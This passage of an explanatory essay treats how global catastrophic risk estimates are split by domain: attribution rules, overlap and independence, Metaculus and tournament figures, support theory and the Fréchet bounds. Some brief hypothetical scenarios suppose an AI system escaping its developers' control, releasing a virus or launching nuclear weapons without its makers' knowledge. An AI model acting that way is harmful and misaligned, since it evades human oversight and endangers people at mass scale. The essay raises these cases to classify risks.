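# Splitting a catastrophic-risk estimate by domain and testing whether the domains are independent

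## What a total risk estimate says and why people split it

A global catastrophe is an event severe enough to kill a large part of humanity or ruin its prospects everywhere at once. The causes usually considered are nuclear war, a pandemic, a supervolcanic eruption and the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these have no series of past cases to count, so researchers ask specialists and forecasters for probabilities. They tend to ask both how likely a catastrophe is from any cause and how likely one is from each particular cause. The first answer is the total risk, the probability that at least one catastrophe of a stated severity happens within a stated period. The classes of cause are called domains, and a table of their probabilities is a decomposition of the risk.

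Many of the published figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years) and 89 experts. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 9%, and the median domain expert put it at 20%.

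### What fixes an estimate

A bare "9%" says very little. It needs an outcome, a period, some account of what sort of probability it is, and an owner.

The outcome causes the most trouble, because people use the same few words for very different events. In the tournament, "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of all people die within five years, which today would be over 800 million deaths. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* questions whether anything in recorded history would qualify, since Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades. "Extinction" in the tournament meant a population below 5,000, so it included near extinction. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%.

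The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more widely, as the loss of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists cases that fit this definition even though people survive, such as a nuclear war that leaves a small population at subsistence level for good, or a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that humanity could permanently lose its influence over civilisation's course while remaining alive and even prosperous. Humanity can therefore lose its long-term potential without a tenth of people dying in any five-year period, and a total risk defined by deaths would exclude that outcome.

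The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, as quoted by Pielke (2024) in *Global Existential Risks*, limits "existential risk" to outcomes that would result in human extinction. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, which reports a survey of 272 AI experts, defines "catastrophic" much more broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a civilisational scale. Its death threshold is about 800 times lower than the tournament's.

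The choice of threshold can reverse the order of the domains. Hadshar and the Institute report that the tournament's superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%).

A risk estimate for one period can't be reliably rescaled to another. The superforecasters put the total risk of catastrophe at 0.85% by 2030, 3.85% by 2050 and 9.05% by 2100, which is close to steady growth. But they put the risk from AI at 2.13% by 2100 and only 0.01% by 2030, whereas shrinking the 2100 figure in proportion to the eight years up to 2030 would give about 0.2%. They expected the AI risk to come later in the century. Ord's total of one in six runs to 2120 and concerns lost potential, so it can't be compared directly with the superforecasters'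 1% for extinction by 2100.

A risk estimate can be either of two kinds of probability, which Rowe and Beard (2018) distinguish in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*. A frequentist probability is based on how often something has happened, and for supervolcanic eruptions there is at least a geological record to work from. A subjective or Bayesian probability is a degree of belief, which its holder revises as evidence comes in. Nearly everyone in this field uses the second kind because they lack the data for the first. These estimates can be very imprecise. For accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia, Rowe and Beard cite a range of 0.001% to 7% a year, held with 90% confidence. They complain that policy makers tend to reduce such ranges to a single number, or to ignore the risk because so little seems to be known about it,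 even though an upper end of 7% is itself a reason for attention.

The wording of a question can also change the answer. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader pointed out that members of the public gave extinction estimates six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds rather than percentages. An Institute staff member replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, though he expected it to be weaker among the tournament's participants.

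Finally, a total risk estimate depends on who makes it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, a difference of more than 150-fold. Discussion does not seem to close such gaps. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament did not change the forecasts of specialists or superforecasters much. So far, the track record does not settle whom to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* shows that specialists and superforecasters performed about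 equally well overall on 38 of the tournament's short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from people using the same word for different outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known individuals' estimates of the chance of AI "doom", from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, and notes that "doom" may mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, depending on the speaker.

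### The arithmetic of two domains

Suppose two domains each have a 10% chance of producing a catastrophe this century. What is the chance that at least one of them does?

Think of 100 equally likely futures. Ten contain catastrophe A and ten contain catastrophe B. Adding ten and ten counts any future that contains both of them twice, so the overlap has to come off once:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

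The two 10% figures leave the overlap open. To fix it, someone has to supply a conditional probability, the chance of B in those futures where A happens:

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

A and B are independent if the probability of B given A equals the probability of B, so learning that one catastrophe happened would not change the chance of the other. In that case P(A and B) is P(A) × P(B), which here is 10% × 10%, or 1%. Out of 100 futures, one would contain both catastrophes and 19 would contain at least one. The chance of escaping both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which also leaves a 19% chance of at least one.

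| How the two 10% risks are related | Chance of both | Chance of B given A | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 10% | 19% |
| Always occur together | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Never occur together | 0% | 0% | 20% |

If two domains each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk can be anywhere from 10% to 20%. If the domains are independent, the total is 19%, near the top of that range, because two unlikely events rarely coincide by chance. A tendency for the catastrophes to occur together can therefore lower the total by up to 9 percentage points, while a tendency for them to occur separately can raise it by at most 1.

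With many domains, the range of possible totals becomes very wide. The experts in *Prioritizing risks from AI* gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. If each of the 18 had a chance of exactly 10% and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If all 18 described the same few bad futures, it would be 10%. They can't all be mutually exclusive, because their chances would add up to 180%. The paper behind the survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says that some of its risk areas overlap or interact, so the 18 figures alone don't determine the total.

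Survey questions can also ask for conditional probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 (again, more than 10% of people dead within five years) if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. Neither number is the expert's overall probability, which would also depend on how likely rapid progress is.

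### Three questions people put to one table

Readers of a domain table often want to know how likely each domain is to cause a catastrophe, how much of the total risk it accounts for, and how much the total would fall without it. These questions have different answers even in the simplest case.

In the earlier example of two independent domains, the total risk is 19%, and domain A has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A accounts for 9.5 points of the total if the two domains, being identical, equally split the 1% chance that both cause catastrophes. If A's catastrophe became impossible while B's risk stayed the same, the total would fall by 9 points, from 19% to 10%.

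The three answers, 10, 9.5 and 9 points, are close when the two catastrophes are independent. Suppose instead that they always occur together. A's probability is still 10%, and its equal share of the 10% total is 5 points. The third answer, how far the total falls if A becomes impossible, depends on why they coincide. If A sets off B, and B never happens otherwise, preventing A reduces the total to zero. If a great-power war sets off both, preventing A leaves B's probability unchanged and the total stays at 10%. A table of domain probabilities would be the same in both cases.

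The 2026 survey shows how easy it is to confuse these questions. Under the rapid-progress condition, the median expert put the risk of catastrophe from any cause at 15% and the risk of AI-related catastrophe at 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute also computed each respondent's ratio of AI-related risk to total risk, and the median was 67%. This ratio answers the second question. A world without AI might avoid less than two-thirds of the danger, because some of the AI-related catastrophes might have happened another way. Forecasters with high ratios argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without it is hard to imagine, while those with low ratios considered the main non-AI dangers substantial in their own right.

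### Who uses the split

How precise a decomposition must be depends on how its probabilities will be used. Rowe and Beard name three uses. Predicting a catastrophe, for example to weigh the costs and benefits of a countermeasure, requires an accurate figure. Setting priorities may require only a ranking. Coordinating different groups requires even less, perhaps an upper or lower bound that everyone can accept for now.

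Governments mostly split risks to set priorities and plan. In the United States, the 2022 act required a federal assessment of global catastrophic risk, and RAND (2024) carried out the analysis under six headings, including AI and asteroids. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is broader and less focused on catastrophe. It is meant for people who plan for emergencies in the public sector, businesses and voluntary organisations. It covers 95 risks, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), and places them on a grid of likelihood against impact. A pandemic has the top impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%.

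That grid is much better for comparing risks than for adding them up, because the likelihoods come in wide bands and refer to a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk. They also cover different periods, five years for accidents and natural hazards but two for malicious acts such as cyber attacks. For some purposes planners don't need the split, because the government also prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services.

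A funder's extra money does not always do the most good where the risk is largest. The tournament's organisers asked participants to divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a hypothetical world that had so far spent nothing. Hadshar reports that AI received the largest allocation nearly every time, even from superforecasters who thought a nuclear catastrophe twice as likely as an AI one. The exception was the superforecasters' final answer on the $50 billion, which put nuclear risk first. One explanation she offers is that they saw AI as currently underfunded.

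The value of reducing one risk also depends on the others. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give an example in which humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one threat and a 40% chance of surviving another, independent threat. Raising the 4% to 9% does more good than raising the 40% to 80%, because humanity must survive both threats, and 9% × 40% (3.6%) is more than 4% × 80% (3.2%). When they asked 783 people to divide $100 million among three independent risks, the participants spread the money too evenly, giving too little to the threats humanity was least likely to survive.

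### Dependence between events and agreement between people

In the 2022 tournament, predictions were highly correlated across topics, with participants who gave higher figures for AI also tending to give higher figures for biological risks and nuclear weapons. This correlation describes differences between forecasters and doesn't show that the domains are dependent. For a total risk estimate, two domains are dependent if learning that one has produced a catastrophe changes the probability that the other will.

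People's estimates of two catastrophes can correlate without anyone believing that the events are dependent, and the reverse is also possible. If half of a group gives 2% to each catastrophe and the other half gives 20% to each, the two sets of answers correlate perfectly across the group, yet every member may believe that the events are independent. If everyone instead gives 10% to each, the answers don't vary, so there is no correlation, though each member may be convinced that the first catastrophe would cause the second.

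Disagreement between people can, however, create dependence in a third person's beliefs. Someone who thinks the 2% camp and the 20% camp are equally likely to be right should put each catastrophe at 11%. If the first catastrophe then happened, that would be evidence for the more pessimistic camp, and the probability of the second should rise to about 18%, even if both camps are right that the events are independent. This dependence comes entirely from not knowing which camp is right, so preventing the first catastrophe would not make the second less likely.

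## Drawing the domains so that each catastrophe is counted once

Domain figures add up correctly only if every possible catastrophe belongs to exactly one domain. Mathematicians call such a division a partition. Familiar headings such as "AI", "pandemics" and "nuclear war" don't form a partition, because a single catastrophe can involve two of them.

Suppose a small group wants to kill as many people as possible but doesn't know how to make a dangerous virus. It uses an AI system to guide it through the design and laboratory work, then releases the virus, and more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Whoever draws up the table has to decide whether to count this as an AI catastrophe, a biological one or both. To do that, they need to decide what the domains classify, and then choose an attribution rule for assigning catastrophes with several causes.

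### Hazard, actor or mechanism

Domains can be classes of hazard (the source of the danger), actor (whoever brings the catastrophe about) or mechanism (how people die). In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) analyses six kinds of AI risk, including the use of AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. For these attacks, Chin names an AI model with dangerous capabilities as the hazard, a human acting on purpose as the actor, and the release of a harmful agent as the event that leads to mass death. An engineered pandemic of this kind would therefore count under AI in a table of hazards, under terrorism in a table of actors, and under disease in a table of mechanisms.

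Even the choice of hazard is debatable. Chin concedes that telling hazards apart from other sources of risk is partly subjective, and treats the model's capabilities as the hazard because people can use them for good or ill. A virologist could just as reasonably call the virus the hazard and the AI system a tool.

Most published tables mix the three approaches. Ord and the organisers of the 2022 tournament both separated engineered from natural pandemics, which splits one mechanism by actor, and then listed AI alongside them. Mixed headings suit the way governments and funders organise their work, but they create most of the overlaps, since an event can belong to one class by its hazard and to another by its mechanism.

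The best split depends on who will use it. A health ministry may benefit most from a split by mechanism, because masks and vaccines are useful no matter who made the virus. A regulator of AI companies needs to know how much of the danger involves AI models, even if the direct cause of death is an infection.

In a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas propose a typology of vulnerabilities and exposures rather than causes. Vulnerabilities are the weaknesses that let a hazard do great harm, and exposure is the extent to which people are in its path. The typology is useful for finding things to repair, such as a food supply that depends on a few exporting regions. It's a poor basis for a probability table, though, because most catastrophes would involve several weaknesses at once.

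### Which cause counts

We can compare attribution rules using 1,000 hypothetical, equally likely futures. In 25, AI causes a catastrophe without any pathogen; in 15, a catastrophic pandemic occurs without AI involvement; and in 10, a pathogen engineered with an AI system's help causes a catastrophic pandemic. No future contains two catastrophes, so the total risk is 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

| Attribution rule | AI | Biological | AI and biological | Sum |
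|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cause | 3.5% | 1.5% | – | 5% |
| Immediate cause | 2.5% | 2.5% | – | 5% |
| "But for" cause | 3.5% | 2.5% | – | 6% |
| Separate class for joint causes | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1% | 5% |
| Equal split between the causes | 3% | 2% | – | 5% |

Five people could agree about everything that might happen and still publish these five tables. In the first, AI is more than twice as dangerous as biology, and in the second the two are equally dangerous.

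A **first-cause rule** assigns the engineered pandemic to the earliest listed domain in the chain of events, which here is AI. Without the restriction to listed domains, the chain would run back past AI to the group's grievances and whatever caused them. But the restriction makes each domain's figure depend on which other domains are listed. If someone adds a row for terrorism, the same pandemic moves there, and the AI figure falls even though AI is no safer.

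Under the **immediate cause** rule, the pandemic goes to biology, the last domain in the chain. This is the easiest rule to apply, because investigators can usually find out what people died of. But the AI row loses many of the scenarios that worry people most. Software can't infect or burn anyone directly, so an AI catastrophe usually kills through a pathogen, a weapon or a breakdown in essential supplies.

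Under a **"but for" test**, a domain counts as a cause if the catastrophe would not have happened without it. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a comparison of public forecasts, quotes a version from a question about human extinction on the forecasting website Metaculus. The event counts as AI-caused if, without substantial involvement of AI within the previous year, it would not have occurred or would have been extremely unlikely. The 2022 tournament's question on nuclear weapons used the same test and suggested applying it by imagining that the weapons had unexpectedly failed and asking whether the event would have become much less likely.

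The engineered pandemic passes this test for both domains, because the group would have failed without the AI system and nobody would have died without the virus. It is therefore counted in both rows, which is why they add up to 6% when the total is 5%. The test can also exclude a domain that matters. If the group had some expertise and the AI system raised its chance of success from 10% to 20%, AI would not count as a cause even though it doubled the risk, because a 10% chance is not "extremely unlikely". Nor would AI count if the group got its help from the AI system eighteen months before the release. And if a nuclear war and an unrelated pandemic each killed a tenth of humanity in the same five years, a strict "but for" test would count neither, because the catastrophe would still have happened if only one of them had occurred.

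A separate class for AI-assisted pandemics avoids the double counting and loses no information. A reader who wants every catastrophe involving AI can add 2.5% and 1% to get 3.5%. But the number of classes grows quickly. Three domains have seven possible combinations and six have 63, most of them too obscure for anyone to estimate. A practical table would have joint classes only for the few pairs that substantially affect the estimate.

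Another option is to divide a joint catastrophe between its causes. In *Which of these disasters will strike the world next?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, a disaster that AI instigates resolves equally to AI and to the main source of harm to people, if that source is on the list. This keeps the sum correct, but the resulting 3% for AI is no longer the probability of any event.

For a table with a few domains, joint classes are the best choice because readers can rebuild the other versions from them. For a longer list, the first-cause or immediate-cause rule will do, as long as the table's author states the rule. "But for" figures work well for questions about single domains, but they can't be added together without subtracting the overlap.

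### Overlap in published forecasts

The 2022 tournament asked about AI and nuclear weapons separately, but its participants often had the same events in mind. Hadshar collects the teams' arguments that AI could cause catastrophe or extinction, and the mechanisms include both biological and nuclear weapons. One team reported that many of its forecasters cited a "super pathogen" that an AI might develop or release, by accident or on purpose. Another thought that armed forces would adopt AI in strategic planning without understanding it well, making nuclear war more likely. A third imagined a military computer virus that learns to improve itself and launches a nuclear attack without its makers' knowledge.

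Not everyone found these routes convincing. One team pointed out that creating a new pathogen takes a lot of laboratory work as well as intelligence, and another pointed out that AI might also speed up countermeasures. But a forecaster who found the routes convincing could properly include an AI-triggered nuclear war in both the AI figure and the nuclear figure.

Ord's table has a similar problem. Michael Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, could not tell what the row for "unaligned artificial intelligence" covered. He listed five possibilities:

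- AI systems that don't try to do what their operators want;
- systems that try, but make catastrophic mistakes;
- systems that faithfully serve a malicious or power-hungry operator;
- systems that pursue what humanity believes it values, when its true values are different;
- systems that cause harm as a by-product of their normal use, for example by destabilising nuclear strategy.

Ord's discussion concentrates on the first but also mentions deliberate misuse. Aird couldn't work out whether Ord's figure of one in ten covered all five or only some of them, with the rest either too small to matter or left out. If the rest were left out, the danger from AI would be greater than one in ten. The engineered pandemic is an example of the third kind. Ord's table has separate rows for AI and engineered pandemics, so a reader who adds it up has to guess whether such a pandemic is counted in one row,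 both or neither.

An unclear rule for assigning deaths to domains can also make forecasters appear to disagree about the world. In 2024 seven members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, estimated the chances that various calamities would directly kill more than a million people in a single year during the next ten years. Their estimates for AI ran from 1% to 40%. One forecaster put the chance of superintelligent AI within the decade at 40%, and the chance of a million AI-caused deaths at 70% if it arrives and 20% if it doesn't. That comes to 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40%, the top of the range, and it counts deaths in wars fought with AI as AI deaths. Another comment on the AI estimates questioned whether they should include AI-caused wars. Some of the 40-fold spread may therefore come from differences in what the forecasters counted as AI deaths.

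Prediction markets have the same problem. Under Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, a commenter suggested that the most likely route was someone using AI to engineer a pandemic, and asked whether that would count. The answer depends on the market. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* describes a Manifold question about AI incidents with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which excludes cases where AI only helps a human develop a weapon, such as an engineered pandemic. Another, about a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030, includes misuse and would count the pandemic.

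### The Metaculus cause shares

In the *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), Metaculus asks its users directly for a split by cause. Users suppose that a global catastrophe occurs (defined much as in the 2022 tournament) and estimate the chance that it will be due to a particular cause, with a separate question for each cause. The answers in 2025 were as follows, with ranges covering the middle half of individual forecasts.

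| Cause | Share | Range | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI failure | 28% | 13–54% | 410 |
| Biotechnology or bioengineered organisms | 23% | 15–35% | 222 |
| Nuclear war | 22% | 12–38% | 272 |
| Other risks | 20.6% | – | 33 |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 10% | 2–40% | 279 |
| Natural pandemics | 9% | 5–17% | 72 |
| Nanotechnology | 2.5% | – | – |
| Sum | 115% | | |

These figures come from copies dated to different months, so their sum is approximate. A set of values from another date added up to 132%, with AI at 34%, nuclear war at 30% and bioengineering at 27%. If every catastrophe had one cause and no future had more than one catastrophe, the shares would add up to 100%.

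Overlap between the causes could explain some of the excess. The AI question covers only catastrophes "resulting principally from" the deployment of AI, which should prevent double counting, but forecasters still have to decide what the principal cause of an engineered pandemic would be. If some attribute it to AI and others to biotechnology, the sum of the domain estimates may count it twice.

The shares can also add up to more than 100% without any confusion, if some futures contain several catastrophes. Aird raised this possibility in the comments on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (Tamay, 2021), a summary of the series by the person who developed it. A nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060 could both be catastrophes "by 2100", and the questions don't seem to be restricted to whichever comes first. In the earlier example of two independent 10% risks, each occurs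 in 10 of every 19 futures that have any catastrophe, so each has a share of 53% and the total is 105%.

*Probability of AI-caused disaster* gives the median Metaculus forecast for a catastrophe from any cause this century as 33%. Multiplying the seven shares in the 115% set by 33% gives a probability for each cause, and combining those as independent risks gives a total of 32.5%. So consistent forecasters would produce shares that sum to about 115% if they believed the causes were independent and read the questions in Aird's way. The same calculation for the 132% set gives a total of 37%, so that set would fit a 33% total only if the catastrophes tended to occur together.

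The same people also didn't answer every question, as a member of Metaculus's staff pointed out in the discussion of Tamay's summary. The range in the number of forecasters per question, from 33 to 410, confirms this. Suppose half the users would split the risk into 60% AI, 20% nuclear war and 20% everything else, and the other half would swap the first two figures. If users answer only about the cause they fear most and about "everything else", the shares will be 60%, 60% and 20%, which add up to 140% even though each person's beliefs add up to 100%.

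The split depends heavily on whose forecasts are counted. In September 2023 Tamay published figures that gave more weight to users with good track records. In those figures, AI had a 6.16% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, nearly half of the 12.7% sum for the seven causes. In the 2025 shares, AI makes up about a quarter. Opinions may have changed in between, but two years of news seems unlikely to explain the whole drop.

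Finally, forecasters have little to gain from tidying up such answers, because they won't learn the outcome for decades, if ever. Ordinary biases of judgement can therefore easily persist. Psychologists have studied one that applies particularly to lists of causes.

### How the list changes the numbers

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments with fault trees, diagrams engineers use to break a failure down into its possible causes. Their tree divided the reasons a car might fail to start into seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, mischief or vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants estimated how many out of every 100 starting failures would come from each branch.

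Other participants received a tree with three of the branches removed. The causes on those branches were still possible, so their share should have moved to "all other problems", but most of it did not.

| Branches missing | "All other problems" with the full tree | What it should have become | What participants gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
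| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |

The missing branches' share went mainly to the branches people could still see. When the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief were missing, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. Car mechanics made the same kind of mistake as students. People also judged a branch more important when the experimenters presented it as two branches.

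Overlap between domains, rather than a failure of imagination, may explain some of this. A participant with no branch for the starting system might reasonably file a bad connection under "battery". But overlap can hardly explain why the residual was less than a third of its proper size in one group and only slightly more than a third in the other.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account in 1994, which they called support theory. It starts from the idea that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has a level of support, s(A), which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

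P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

When someone unpacks A into separate parts, A₁ and A₂, the parts together have at least as much support as the original description:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the others more vivid.

Tversky and Koehler asked 120 Stanford undergraduates about causes of death in the United States. Half judged the probability that a person chosen at random from the previous year's deaths had died of each cause on a list, and the other half estimated the percentage of all deaths due to each cause. Some lists had a broad heading and others had its parts. Students who judged the probability of "natural causes" gave 58% on average. Those who judged its parts separately gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which add up to 73%. The longer list improved the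 estimate in this case, since natural causes account for about nine in ten American deaths.

Support theory predicts that shares will add up to more than 100% in a series like the one on Metaculus, where each page names one cause and groups the alternatives as "something else". Suppose seven causes have equal support of 1. A forecaster who kept all the alternatives in mind would compare 1 with 6 and give each cause 1/7, or 14.3%, and the seven shares would add up to 100%. If grouping the alternatives reduced their support from 6 to 5.1, each cause would get 1/6.1, or 16.4%, and the sum would be 115%. That 15% reduction would be enough to produce the whole 2025 excess. The two-catastrophe explanation could also account for all of it, and we can't tell from the shares alone which is right.

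Asking the same people to divide 100 points among all the causes would remove the excess but not the bias. The fault-tree participants had to account for 100 failures and still assigned too few to the causes they couldn't see. A table with separate rows for engineered pandemics, natural pandemics and laboratory accidents will probably get a higher biological total than a table with one row for disease, even from the same forecasters. Anyone collecting estimates can check for this by giving half the group the split version and the other half the single row. If the totals differ much, the domain figures depend partly on how the table is divided into rows.

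### The size of the residual

The fault-tree results show why the residual domain needs a careful estimate. It has to cover every cause without its own row, including causes nobody has thought of, and people tend to assign it too little probability.

The Ragnarök series began in October 2018 without a question about causes outside its list. In May 2021 Benjamin Todd suggested, in the comments on Tamay's summary, that Metaculus might add one, and Tamay opened a question on "other risks" that December. Its estimate of 20.6% is close to the one for nuclear war, but it comes from only 33 forecasters.

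Samotsvety's forecasters gave their residual category, "the unexpected", a 21% chance of causing more than a million deaths in a year within the decade. Only war (23%) and natural pandemics (22%) ranked higher, and AI was at 10%. One forecaster found it funny that the category ranked so high after the group had tried to list everything that could plausibly go wrong.

The 21% for "the unexpected" included several risks that the group had thought of but not estimated separately, among them nuclear war, large regional conflicts, widespread civil disorder, and famine from ecosystem collapse. Samotsvety also let an event count under every heading that fitted it, so a nuclear war could count under "war" as well. Only four people gave an estimate for this row, and their estimates ranged from 15% to 30%. Because the threshold was only a million deaths, the 21% can't be used in a table of global catastrophes.

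Ord avoids part of this problem by using two rows. His "other anthropogenic risks", at about one in 50, are known dangers such as nanotechnology and permanent dystopia. He puts "unforeseen anthropogenic risks" at about one in 30, which Aird noticed is about 33 times Ord's figure for nuclear war. The separation is worth copying because researchers can study a neglected danger and later give it its own row, but they can only make general preparations for an unforeseen one.

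The unforeseen row makes up a fifth of Ord's total of one in six, and that share is close to the Metaculus figure of 20.6% for "other risks". The resemblance doesn't mean much, since the outcomes and periods differ and the Metaculus question also covers known causes that have no question of their own. One of the Samotsvety forecasters suggested a better check, which is to go through past catastrophes and count how many would have been missing from a list drawn up beforehand. If a fifth were missing, a residual of 2% would be hard to defend.

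### Ten scenarios and two people

A list of domains can be tested before it has any numbers. Two people independently assign the same ten scenarios to domains, then compare their answers. The scenarios should include some that are hard to classify, since everyone will agree about an ordinary flu pandemic. Here is an invented example with four domains and no attribution rule.

| Scenario | First person | Second person |
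|---|---|---|
| A group makes and releases a virus with an AI system's help | AI | Biological |
| An AI system outside its developers' control releases a virus | AI | Biological |
| A deadly flu spreads from poultry to people | Biological | Biological |
| A virus escapes from a research laboratory | Biological | Biological |
| A faulty AI warning system sets off a nuclear exchange | AI | Nuclear |
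| A border war between two nuclear powers escalates | Nuclear | Nuclear |
| Smoke from a nuclear war causes a worldwide famine | Nuclear | Nuclear |
| A government losing a nuclear war releases smallpox, which kills most of the victims | Nuclear | Biological |
| A supervolcano ruins several years of harvests | Residual | Residual |
| AI systems running power grids fail together, cutting off food and water | AI | AI |

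They agree on six out of ten. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, because both people use the same four labels. Given how often each person used each label, they would agree on 24% of scenarios by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (0.60 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.47

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so 0.47 is a poor result for a list meant to assign each catastrophe to one domain.

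All four disagreements arise because the first person classifies scenarios by their first cause and the second by their immediate cause. A written rule on which cause to use would settle them. Other problems come from the domains themselves. If two people following the same rule still disagree about the laboratory escape, for example, the line between natural and engineered pandemics needs redrawing. If they keep putting likely scenarios in the residual, the list is missing a domain.

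Some disagreements aren't worth fixing. A dispute about smallpox at the end of a nuclear war hardly affects either figure if the scenario is very improbable. A dispute about AI-assisted pandemics matters more because it could move a large part of the biological risk into another row. After changing the rule or the headings, the two people should try again with ten new scenarios, because they will remember how they settled the old ones. Even full agreement on ten is only moderate evidence, since two people who would disagree about one scenario in ten still have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of agreeing on all ten. It is therefore worth using more scenarios for an important table.

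## Adding up the domain figures and checking them against the total

Even when a table has clear rows and a written attribution rule, the right formula for combining the rows into a total depends on what the figures mean and how much is known about their overlaps. Suppose domains A, B and C have a 10%, 6% and 4% chance, respectively, of causing a catastrophe by 2100.

### Sums, products and bounds

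Adding the three figures gives 20%, which is the total risk only if no future counts under two domains. An attribution rule keeps a single catastrophe out of two rows, but a future with two separate catastrophes would still count twice. The sum is exact if each row gives the chance that its cause strikes first while all the other causes are also operating. Statisticians call this a crude probability, and crude probabilities never overlap because only one cause can strike first. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sets the same condition for AI catastrophes. Analysts can simplify by grouping scenarios, but the groups must be disjoint, with no event in two of them, before anyone aggregates their probabilities.

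People who estimate the risk of nuclear war probably don't subtract the futures in which something else gets there first. Their answers are likely to be closer to net probabilities, the chance that a cause would strike if the other causes were absent. If the causes are independent, the way to combine net probabilities is to multiply the chances of escaping each one:

Total = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

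For A, B and C, the chance of escaping all three is 0.90 × 0.94 × 0.96, or 81.2%, so the total is 18.8%. The same formula works for years instead of domains. Samotsvety counted four pandemics in the past hundred years that were deadly enough for its question, or 4% a year, and calculated the chance of at least one in the next ten years as 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 33.5%. Adding 4% ten times would give 40%.

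If the domains aren't independent, the general formula is inclusion and exclusion, which extends the two-domain rule:

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C)

Adding the three single figures counts a future with all three catastrophes three times, and subtracting the pairs removes it three times, so the last term adds it back once. The formula is always correct, but it requires probabilities that hardly anyone estimates. A table with nine rows has 36 pairs and 84 triples.

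Sienicki and Sienicki avoid the problem for AI by using two branches that can't overlap. They multiply the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe by the chance that it leads to extinction or another permanent loss, then add the chance of a permanent loss without any such catastrophe. This needs no assumption about independence. A list of domains can work the same way, with rows for A, for B without A, and for C without either. Those rows add up exactly to the total, but the row for B no longer shows the whole risk from B.

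When nobody knows the overlaps, the figures still limit the total. It can't be less than the largest single figure, because A alone strikes in 10% of futures. It can't be more than the sum, because every future with a catastrophe appears in at least one row. These limits are the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

largest pᵢ ≤ total ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ (or 100%, if the sum is larger)

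The total equals the lower bound if B and C occur only in futures where A occurs, and the upper bound if no two of them occur in the same future.

| What the rows are, or what is known | Formula | Total for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of striking first | Plain sum | 20% |
| Independent risks | One minus the product of the chances of escape | 18.8% |
| Risks with every overlap known | Inclusion and exclusion | One exact figure |
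| Risks with no overlap known | Fréchet bounds | 10% to 20% |

### How known overlaps narrow the range

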